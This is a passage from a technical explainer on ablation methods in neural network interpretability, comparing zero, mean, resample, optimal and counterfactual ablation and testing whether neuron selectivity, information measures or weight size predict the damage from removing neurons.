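Mean ablation always gives the smallest disturbance, but a small disturbance can still be harmful. The second neuron already outputs 0 on 90% of the images, so zero ablation changes nothing on those images and gives the later layers a value they often receive. Mean ablation changes the activation on every image to a value that the neuron never produces.

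Kousar and Zia used the variance argument to predict that resampling would do more damage than mean ablation in MambaVision, since its disturbance is √2 times as large. In the smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage for seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less for none. The extra loss averaged 0.18 points per block, so a replacement taken from real images can do more damage than an artificial constant. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

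### The best constant

Li and Janson ask how well the network could have performed without the component, with everything else fixed. They use optimal ablation to answer this, because no other replacement that is independent of the image gives a lower expected loss.

To see why, let g(a) be the expected loss with the neuron clamped to a:

g(a) = E[L(p(x; a), p(x))]

Suppose a researcher replaces the activation with A, which may be a constant or may be random, as in resampling. Because A is independent of the image, the images on which A happens to equal a are no different on average from any others. The expected loss on those images is therefore g(a), and the overall expected loss is the average of g over the possible values of A. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value that g can take, so

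E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

If resampling replaces a neuron's activation with 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and the corresponding losses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the expected loss under resampling is 0.6. Replacing the activation with the best constant gives a loss of at most 0.3, since the researcher could choose 1.

The proof holds only if A is independent of the image, so it doesn't cover added noise, which leaves part of the original activation in place, or a reconstruction from neighbouring neurons, such as Safaai and colleagues used. It also assumes that the researcher has found the true minimum for the images in question. A constant fitted on one set of images could do slightly worse than the mean on another.

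Li and Janson argue that any loss beyond that of the optimal constant is due to spoofing. Both the optimal constant and the worse replacement remove all the information that the activation carried about the image, so the extra loss must come from what the worse replacement put in its place. Even the best constant may mislead the network somewhat. If every possible activation points strongly to some particular kind of image, no value can signal to the later layers that the information is missing.

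They measured this excess in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They ablated each of its 156 attention heads and blocks in turn. For comparison, they included counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with the one from the same sentence with different names. This preserves most of the context, so it should give the later layers less misleading information.

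| Method | Mean increase in loss | Optimal ablation's increase as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this reasoning, spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths from zero ablation for the median component. These figures come from one language model and one narrow task, and the components are much larger than neurons. The inequality also applies to image classifiers, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

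Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. It requires a separate optimisation for every neuron or group, and the best constants for a group may not be the best ones for its members when each is ablated alone. Li and Janson also acknowledge that fitted constants could activate a mechanism that the intact network does not use for the task.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to replace a neuron's activation with if the rest of the network is linear in that activation and the loss is a squared difference. This is because σ² + (μ − a)², where μ and σ² are the activation's mean and variance, is smallest when the constant a equals μ. ReLU and softmax are nonlinear, so the mean is only a reasonable guess in an image classifier.

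### Loss and accuracy can disagree

The inequality concerns loss, so a constant that minimises the loss need not give the smallest accuracy drop. Suppose the intact network labels ten images correctly and with near certainty, and consider two constants:

| | Probability of the correct class | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant A | 0.9 on nine images, 0.001 on one | 0.79 | 90% |
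| Constant B | 0.6 on eight images, 0.4 on two | 0.59 | 80% |

With only two classes, constant B has the lower loss but makes twice as many mistakes. The proof would also work with the error rate in place of the loss, but it would then give a different constant. That constant would be hard to find by gradient descent, because a small change in a usually leaves every predicted label the same.

Li and Janson give an example in which the two measures differ completely. A classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the classifier instead receives the component's activation from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. If the two inputs are equally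 common, resampling causes this error half the time, so the expected loss is infinite and accuracy is 50%. With the information missing, accuracy is also 50% if the classifier breaks ties at random.

Their loss also compares the ablated network with the intact network rather than with the correct labels. Any change in the probabilities therefore counts as damage, even if it corrects a mistake. Accuracy can rise after an ablation, as it did for the digit 5 in the network of Meyes and colleagues, but this loss cannot fall below its value for the intact network.

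### Zero and mean ablation in ReLU networks

The evidence from ReLU classifiers is mixed. Morcos and colleagues compared cumulative zero and mean ablation in their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using a separate mean for each position in a channel. Zero ablation was significantly less damaging, so they used it in all their other experiments. They warn that clamping a neuron to a value very unlikely given its usual activations could reduce accuracy drastically. This may explain why mean ablation did more damage, since ReLU neurons often output exactly 0, and one that does so on most images may seldom output anything close to its mean.

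Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage of zero ablation in general. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and larger ones with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They varied the activation function and the regulariser. For each setting, they trained 50 networks (35 for CIFAR-10) from different random starts. Then they ablated neurons cumulatively, one layer at a time, in orders based on how informative each neuron was about the class.

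Which method did less harm depended on the activation function, the regulariser and the order of removal. For ReLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they report the following:

- With dropout, zero ablation did less harm, and the difference was large in the second hidden layer.
- With an L2 penalty, the results were less clear, and mean ablation sometimes did less harm.
- Overall, mean ablation was sometimes better in the first hidden layer, where the difference was very small. Zero ablation was better most of the time in the second, where the difference was larger.

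Li and Janson's account of spoofing may explain the dropout result. In a network trained with dropout, the later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing value, so the accuracy drop after zero ablation is a cleaner measure, mostly reflecting lost information. But training with dropout also favors keeping spare copies of that information, which makes the network being measured more redundant.

Unlike dropout, an L2 penalty does not train the later layers to work with missing neurons. If a researcher zero-ablates one network trained with dropout and another trained with an L2 penalty, the dropout network may look more robust partly because it was trained with some neurons set to zero. Repeating the test with mean ablation would help show how much of the difference depends on the replacement value.

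There is little evidence about the effect of weight decay on this comparison. Amjad and colleagues used a single penalty coefficient, 0.0001, so their results cannot show whether stronger decay favours zero or mean ablation. They also trained with RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, for which an L2 penalty and true weight decay are different procedures. For an inactive neuron, the choice of ablation method makes no difference. Its mean and every resampled value are zero, and zero is already an optimal constant because it leaves the network's output unchanged.

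### Comparisons in transformers

Pochinkov and colleagues compared zero, mean, peak and resample ablation in a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides the picture into patches and uses attention heads to pass information between them. They removed randomly chosen neurons from its attention heads in steps of 10% and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. For resample ablation, they took activations from images of random pixels instead of photographs. The table below gives averages over three random selections, and the 50% column also gives their spread.

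| Method | Accuracy with 50% removed | Loss with 50% removed | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 47.7% ± 3.6 | 2.52 | 0.20% |
| Mean | 48.7% ± 5.4 | 2.47 | 0.17% |
| Zero | 48.7% ± 2.5 | 2.46 | 0.50% |
| Resample (random pixels) | 39.3% ± 1.8 | 3.22 | 0.37% |

The intact network had an accuracy of 80.3% and a loss of 0.77. Results for the three constants were statistically indistinguishable, and the choice of neurons to remove mattered much more than the choice of constant to replace them. With 90% of the neurons removed, accuracy under every method was close to 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

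Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the constants performed so similarly because most of these neurons have activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide. A minority have a peak elsewhere or more than one peak. These neurons have no ReLU, and the similarity may not carry over to neurons that do, since those cannot output negative values. The poor result for resampling is also specific to this set-up, because random pixels are much less like the training images than a second photograph would be.

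Peak ablation did better in language models. The intact Mistral 7B predicted the next word or word fragment with 60.1% accuracy. Removing half of its attention neurons lowered accuracy to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling, tried with three kinds of random input, gave accuracies between 17.9% and 27.0%.

In more recent studies of language models, the ablation method tends to change the size of an effect more than which components matter most. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics. Performance on the mathematics test fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread across random samples of the data. *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds the same top-ranked component in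 GPT-2 small under both methods, but with a different effect size.

The choice of replacement can still change the whole ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests how well removing heads one at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691, random values with a matched mean and spread 0.699, and mean ablation 0.753. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for how heads behave when others are missing, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. In this test, accounting for interactions raised the score more than choosing the best replacement did.

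Researchers disagree about which method should be the default. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary because nothing makes it a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero and mean ablation can both produce activations unlike those in normal use. Its main analysis uses counterfactual ablation, with the other two methods as checks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. *Thinking Sparks!* also uses zero ablation, because mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal.

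### Searching for a small sufficient set

The choice of replacement value matters even more when a program searches for the neurons to remove. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task while everything else is ablated. A network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible circuits of 10 neurons, so some may give the right answers only because of the values that replaced the other neurons.

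Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the cat score and another subtracts 3 from it. Ablating either neuron alone could change the answer, but ablating both leaves the score unchanged. A search that keeps as few neurons as possible will discard the pair, and the remaining circuit will look sufficient even though the intact network uses both neurons. A search over many neurons can also find combinations of removals whose errors happen to cancel. Critics of such searches argue that zero or mean ablation of a large set can therefore produce almost any desired result with the very few neurons that remain.

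A stricter test is to ablate only some of the discarded neurons at a time. If they are irrelevant, the network should give the same answers whichever of them are present. The researcher can choose these subsets at random or use an optimiser to search for the subset that does the most damage. The optimiser needs limits, such as having to use the same subset for a whole batch. Otherwise, it could break a sound circuit by exploiting chance details of individual inputs.

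This objection complicates one of Li and Janson's results. They compared circuits found by automatic search with one that researchers had worked out by hand for the name-completion task. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing makes the hand-made circuit look worse than it is under the older methods. But cancelling errors could also make the searched circuits look better than they are, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

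### Refitting after removal

All the methods so far keep the remaining weights fixed, so they measure how much the trained network depends on a neuron. A researcher can instead refit some of those weights after removing the neuron, which measures whether the remaining neurons can compensate for its loss.

Suppose a readout, the final layer that turns activations into class scores, adds the activations of two identical neurons, each with a weight of 1. Removing one neuron with the weights frozen halves their combined contribution. Mean ablation restores the average of the missing half but not its variation from image to image. Refitting the readout can double the remaining neuron's weight, which restores the original scores exactly.

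Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used refitting to measure how much information a layer holds in duplicate. They took networks trained on ImageNet, froze the weights, chose random neurons from the last layer before the readout, and trained a new readout on those neurons alone for a different classification task. In ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, using 20% of that layer's 2,048 neurons gave accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

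They define diffused redundancy as the largest share of randomly chosen neurons that a researcher can discard while the refitted readout keeps a given fraction of the full layer's accuracy. For a fraction of 90%, the shares were:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (vision transformer) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
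| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The two tasks with about 100 classes needed more neurons, which Nanda and colleagues suggest may be due to the number of classes. Results varied little between random selections, so the useful information was spread across the layer. For large enough k, k random neurons did about as well as the first k principal components, the k weighted combinations of neurons that capture the most variation in the layer. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with a narrower layer, the redundancy fell sharply. Surprisingly, regularisers that discourage correlated activations between neurons made no difference to it. Discarding neurons also widened the differences in accuracy between classes, which average accuracy doesn't show.

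These results do not show that the original network would still work with 80% of those neurons missing, because the new readout was trained on only the neurons that remained, while the original readout has weights for all 2,048. The tasks were also new, and most had far fewer classes than ImageNet. Pruning often retrains all the remaining weights, not just the readout, so a pruned network that recovers its accuracy is even weaker evidence of what the original depended on.

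## Which properties of a neuron predict the damage?

Ablation is slow because every neuron or group needs its own run through the test images. Researchers have looked for a property that is quick to compute and predicts how far accuracy will fall when a neuron is removed. One candidate is how differently the neuron responds to different classes, which takes a single run through labelled images to measure for every neuron. Another is the size of the neuron's weights, which requires no images.

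### Four measures of a neuron's response

Morcos and colleagues measure class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's highest average activation on any class, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A convolutional channel's activation on an image is its average over the positions in the grid. A neuron that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the average response is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron responds to only one class.

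The index can be misleading because it compares only averages. A neuron that is active on only one cat image in a thousand, and on nothing else, still gets a perfect score of 1, while a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score.

The other three measures come from information theory. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, first reduce a neuron's activation on each image to an on-off value T. For a ReLU neuron, T is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. With Y for the image's label and P for frequencies over the images, the measures are:

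- **Entropy:** H(T) = −Σₜ P(t) log₂ P(t). This measures how much T varies. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the neuron is active on half of the images, and is zero if the neuron is always or never active.
- **Mutual information:** I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y). This measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about the label. The term H(T | Y) is the entropy of T within a class, averaged over the classes.
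- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity:** the largest value, over all classes y, of Σₜ P(t | y) log₂[P(t | y)/P(t)]. The sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares how often the neuron is active on class y with how often it is active overall.

The table applies all four measures to imaginary neurons in a task with ten equally common classes.

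| Neuron's activation | Class selectivity | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every cat, 0 on everything else | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 1 on five of the classes, 0 on the other five | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on half the images of every class, 0 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 on every cat, 1 on everything else | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cat neuron in the top row is active on 10% of the images, so its entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits. The label determines whether it is active, so H(T | Y) is zero and the mutual information is also 0.47 bits. It is active on 100% of cat images and 10% of images overall, so its KL selectivity is log₂ 10 = 3.32.

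The neuron that responds to five classes carries more information about the label than the cat neuron does, but both selectivity measures rank it lower. The neuron that is active on half of every class has the highest possible entropy but carries no information about the label. The last neuron's activation identifies cats perfectly, but its on-off value is always 1, so the three information measures don't reflect this. Amjad and colleagues also tried dividing activations into more than two levels, which made little difference to their results.

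Mutual information is the average of a divergence over the classes, and KL selectivity is the maximum of that divergence, so KL selectivity is always at least as large as mutual information. All four measures describe one neuron at a time, so they cannot detect redundancy or synergy between neurons.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

Morcos and colleagues compared each neuron's selectivity with the rise in test loss after ablating it. In their MNIST network the rank correlation was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In their CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In their ImageNet network, ablating highly selective channels did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Mutual information was also a poor predictor, although the results were slightly less consistent. They concluded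 that explanations of a network based on its most selective neurons may be misleading.

This conclusion concerns overall performance. A selective channel can still be vital to a single class, as Zhou and colleagues found. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a sound classifier, where zeroing class-specific neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes and zeroing random neurons had no effect. The conclusion also does not cover selectivity for simpler features. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which ablating early filters that prefer edges at a particular angle did more harm than ablating unselective filters.

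### Ranking neurons across a network and within a layer

Amjad and colleagues tested whether the three information measures predict damage in five fully connected networks:

| Dataset | Neurons in each hidden layer | Random initialisations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 100 | 50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100, 100 | 50 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small network) | 20, 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |
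| CIFAR-10 ("funnel" network) | 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | 35 |

As in their comparison of zero and mean ablation, they varied the activation function and the regulariser. Their alternative to ReLU was the sigmoid function, which squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For each trained network they then did the following:

1. They computed the three measures for every neuron on validation images, a fifth of the training set that they had kept out of training.
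2. They ranked the neurons by one of the measures.
3. They set neurons to zero cumulatively, starting from either the bottom or the top of the ranking, and recorded test accuracy.
4. They compared the resulting curve with one for neurons removed in random order.

The experiments removed neurons cumulatively because the networks had so many spare neurons that removing a single one often had a negligible effect. If a measure predicts importance, accuracy should fall more slowly than in the random control when low-ranked neurons are removed first, and faster when high-ranked neurons are removed first.

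Ranking all the neurons of a network together did not work. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy left accuracy 51.2 points below that of the random control, whereas a useful measure would have left it above the control. With an L2 penalty instead of dropout, the difference was 0.2 points, well within chance variation.

Ranking each layer separately gave very different results. In the first hidden layer of the same MNIST networks trained with dropout, they removed 80 of the 100 neurons in order of mutual information:

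| Neurons removed first | Accuracy compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Lowest mutual information | 21.9 points higher |
| Highest mutual information | 47.4 points lower |

The reported p-value for both rows is 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, the lowest that the usual approximation to the statistical test can give with 50 networks, so each difference had the same sign in every network. Fashion-MNIST networks trained with an L2 penalty showed the same pattern for KL selectivity. With 80 first-layer neurons removed, accuracy was 15.2 points above the random control when the least selective were removed first and 30.7 points below it when the most selective were removed first.

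With only 20 neurons left in the layer, these figures mainly show which neurons can keep the network working. The 20 most informative neurons did this far better than the 20 least informative, with a gap of 69.3 points on MNIST. A neuron's mutual information could still poorly predict the damage from removing it alone, when 99 others remain.

### Simpson's paradox

Amjad and colleagues explain the contrast between the two rankings as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Here is a made-up example with four neurons:

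| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information | Accuracy drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

In each layer, ablating the neuron with higher mutual information does more damage. Across all four neurons, however, the rank correlation between mutual information and damage is −0.6, because neurons in the second layer have higher mutual information but cause less damage.

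The layers of the real networks differed in the same two ways. Neurons in the first hidden layer detect general features that are useful for many classes. The second layer combines these into features closer to the classes, so its individual neurons carried more information about the label. Removing them did less damage, though, probably because many of them were redundant. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing 80 random neurons from the first layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than removing 80 from the second.

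Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of the whole network by mutual information or entropy and removed the 101 lowest. With dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron, and entropy followed a similar pattern, so they removed almost the entire first layer. This damaged the network because all information from the pixels has to pass through that layer. Random removal left about half of each layer. They advise against comparing these measures across layers at all.

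They also argue that the paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. This explanation fits the MNIST network best, because Morcos and colleagues pooled its layers. But for their convolutional networks, they also looked at each layer separately, and the relationship did not become positive. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

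Pooling cannot explain these results, but the experiments differ in other ways. Morcos and colleagues removed one channel at a time from convolutional networks trained with batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons from fully connected networks, and their rankings also largely failed when they trained the networks with both batch normalisation and dropout. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

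### Where the layer-by-layer ranking fails

Even within a layer, the measures work only under some conditions. Amjad and colleagues report several exceptions:

- In the second hidden layer of the MNIST networks, the order of removal made little difference. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons had a negligible effect, but random removal did about as well, which they attribute to redundancy.
- In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with an L2 penalty, random removal did less harm than removal by mutual information or KL selectivity in either direction. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line, which they interpret as a possible sign of synergy.
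- In the small Fashion-MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the least selective first-layer neurons did more harm than random removal. They suggest that a layer of 20 neurons is too small to reserve any for a single class.
- In the second layer of the funnel networks trained with an L2 penalty, more than half of the neurons had an entropy of zero, but removing them still reduced accuracy. These neurons were active on every image, so any information they carried was in the strength of their activation, which the on-off value ignores.
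- With sigmoid activation functions, the relationship was generally weak and inconsistent.

Some of the successes also show only that a measure can identify inactive neurons. In the third layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with an L2 penalty, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing these 70 reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 180 had almost no effect. The measures separated the two sets perfectly, but any measure that gives inactive neurons a score of zero would do the same. Ranking the active neurons correctly is harder. Since weight decay can make neurons inactive, it could make such measures look better without improving how they rank the active ones.

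### Changing selectivity during training

All these experiments ablate neurons after training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that the network learned its weights with those neurons present. Ablation can show that a trained network relies on a selective neuron, but another network might have learned the task equally well without selective neurons. Ablation can also make an essential property look unimportant when other neurons compensate for the ablated one.

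They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − αS

S is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. Since training lowers the loss, a negative α discourages selectivity, a positive α encourages it, and α = 0 leaves training unchanged. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts.

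In ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no extra term. Accuracy fell below that level only when α was more negative than −3.

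On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos could reduce the average selectivity of ResNet20 by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In a variant of the convolutional network VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.5%.

Encouraging selectivity was harmful in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. In ResNet18, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had fallen to about 25% by α = 5.

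They checked two alternative explanations:

- **Hidden selectivity:** A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty generally reduced selectivity there too, although not in the last two convolutional layers.
- **Inactive neurons:** Encouraging selectivity produced more inactive neurons in ResNet20, which might have caused its loss of accuracy. They repeated the experiment with a variant of ReLU that lets a small signal through for negative sums. This eliminated the inactive neurons, but most of the loss of accuracy remained.

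These results are good evidence that an image classifier does not need the level of selectivity it normally learns. They do not show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are unimportant, because the penalty changes every neuron and produces a different network. The gain on Tiny ImageNet may also come partly from a general regularising effect of the penalty. All the networks used a weight decay of 0.0001, so the experiment cannot show whether the results depend on weight decay.

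Selectivity also seems to matter more at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and fell over the next few. Discouraging selectivity from the beginning substantially lowered final accuracy, but doing so only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They suggest that the selective neurons in a finished network are mostly left over from this early phase.

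Ranadive and colleagues also ablated channels at different stages of training, zeroing the most selective first. In most early and middle parts of the network, this did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than zeroing channels in random order. In the last part of the network, just before the output, it did more damage than random ablation throughout training. They ranked channels from several neighbouring layers together, which still mixes layers, but much less than ranking across a whole network.

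*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) also found a mismatch between what neurons respond to and what they contribute. It identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring only those neurons did not improve the reconstructed image.

### The size of a neuron's weights

Weight size is the simplest measure of all. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, define it for a filter with n weights as the average of their squares:

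size = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ²

Weight size might predict damage because filters with small weights are thought to detect less important features. Molchanov and colleagues add that an L2 penalty can help by pushing the weights of unimportant filters towards zero. If so, weight size should predict damage better in networks trained with weight decay.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. The two-pixel neuron from the first section has incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles its activation, and halving the outgoing weight to 0.75 cancels the change. The network's answers and the damage from zeroing the neuron stay the same, but the size of its incoming weights, as defined above, rises from 2.5 to 10. Without weight decay, both versions have the same loss. With an L2 penalty, the original version has a lower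 loss, because the squares of its three weights sum to 7.25, compared with 20.56 for the rescaled version.

Molchanov and colleagues propose a score that avoids this problem by also using the gradient. If C is the loss and h the neuron's activation, the slope ∂C/∂h shows how fast the loss changes with the activation. Extending that slope in a straight line down to h = 0 gives an estimate of the damage from zero ablation:

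|C(h = 0) − C(h)| ≈ |h × ∂C/∂h|

If a neuron's activation is 0.3 and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of activation, removing the neuron should raise the loss by about 0.15. This estimate is called the Taylor criterion, after the Taylor expansion it comes from. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives the estimate for every neuron. The estimate becomes unreliable if the loss curves sharply between the current activation and zero, and it ignores interactions between neurons.

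*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compares both kinds of score with measured damage in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Score | First convolution in each block | Second convolution in each block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Taylor criterion | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Weight size therefore predicted the damage fairly well in this network, and the Taylor criterion predicted it somewhat better. The correlations are higher when all the layers are taken together, so differences between layers may have improved the predictions here, whereas they made the information measures of Amjad and colleagues misleading.

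Weight size and class selectivity do not identify the same neurons. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and the sum of a filter's absolute weights in their ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network.

### Single large weights

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is one connection between two neurons. Zeroing one weight leaves the rest of the neuron working, so their results do not show how much damage losing a whole neuron would do.

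They trained LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They then ranked the weights by absolute value and, separately, by how far accuracy fell when they zeroed each weight alone. The top tenths of the two rankings had at most about 25% of their weights in common. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so a weight's size predicts its importance only weakly.

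The true relationship may be stronger than this figure suggests. Chen and colleagues used test sets of 6,000 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. Most of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights can change only a few answers, if any, so the accuracy ranking is full of ties and chance differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is more reliable for LeNet-5 than for the larger networks. In another test, with LeNet on charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42%, although that network was only about 55% accurate.

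Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth, without removing any, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random tenth. Dividing the weights instead lowered accuracy by 79.3 points for the largest tenth and 3.3 points for a random tenth. But division changes large weights by larger amounts, so addition is the fairer comparison.

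Finally, they zeroed a tenth of the weights, held them at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 passes through the training images. The paper's abstract and results section give incompatible results for removing the largest tenth. According to the abstract, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level. According to the results section, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, and did not recover. Dividing the largest weights had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 79.3 points, so it must have started at 79% or more, and falling to chance is a loss of about 70 points. LeNet-5 also lost accuracy but stayed above chance, so the abstract's figure may describe that network.

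When Chen and colleagues removed any tenth of the weights other than the largest, the networks recovered. Removing smaller groups within the largest tenth showed that, in the two ResNets, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. They suggest that the networks may fail to recover from losing the whole top tenth partly because of lost capacity. The number of missing weights cannot be the whole reason, since every tenth contains the same number.

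Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. Each channel's learned scale usually starts at 1, far above a typical filter weight. ResNet-50 has about 26,000 of these scales, roughly 0.1% of its trainable numbers. If the ranking included them, the top band would consist largely of scales, and zeroing a scale stops the channel from responding to the image. LeNet-5 in its usual form has no batch normalisation, which would fit its milder loss. The paper's definitions mention only filter weights and biases, so it is unclear whether the ranking included the scales.

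The paper also does not report using weight decay during training. It lists the optimiser as Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and mentions weight decay only as one reason for resetting the removed weights to zero during retraining. The experiment therefore cannot show whether weight decay strengthens the relationship between weight size and importance, as Molchanov and colleagues' reasoning predicts.

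## Groups formed by how neurons respond

Removing a single neuron from a large classifier often does too little damage to measure reliably. Removing a group does more, but a layer of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible groups of 10, too many to test them all. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing groups. One option is to record how each neuron responds to a set of images, then ablate neurons with similar responses as a group.

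Suresh and Carter (2020), in *Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters*, grouped AlexNet's neurons into clusters by their activations. They counted every position in every channel as a separate neuron, for a total of 658,272. Removing certain clusters reduced the network's sensitivity to either animate or inanimate objects by 0.6 to 0.8. However, they chose the number of clusters that maximized the contrast between the two categories, so the result partly reflects that choice.

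In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) mapped the neurons of three small image classifiers so that neurons with similar activations lay close together. They then coloured the maps by activity, by selectivity and by the damage from ablating each neuron alone. Different clusters stood out under each measure, and the researchers concluded that no single measure describes a neuron's role.

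### The activity grid

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, combine selectivity with activity. For each target class and each layer, they do the following:

1. They measure each neuron's average activation on images of the target class, a, and on a random selection of other classes, b. These two numbers place the neuron as a point on a plane.
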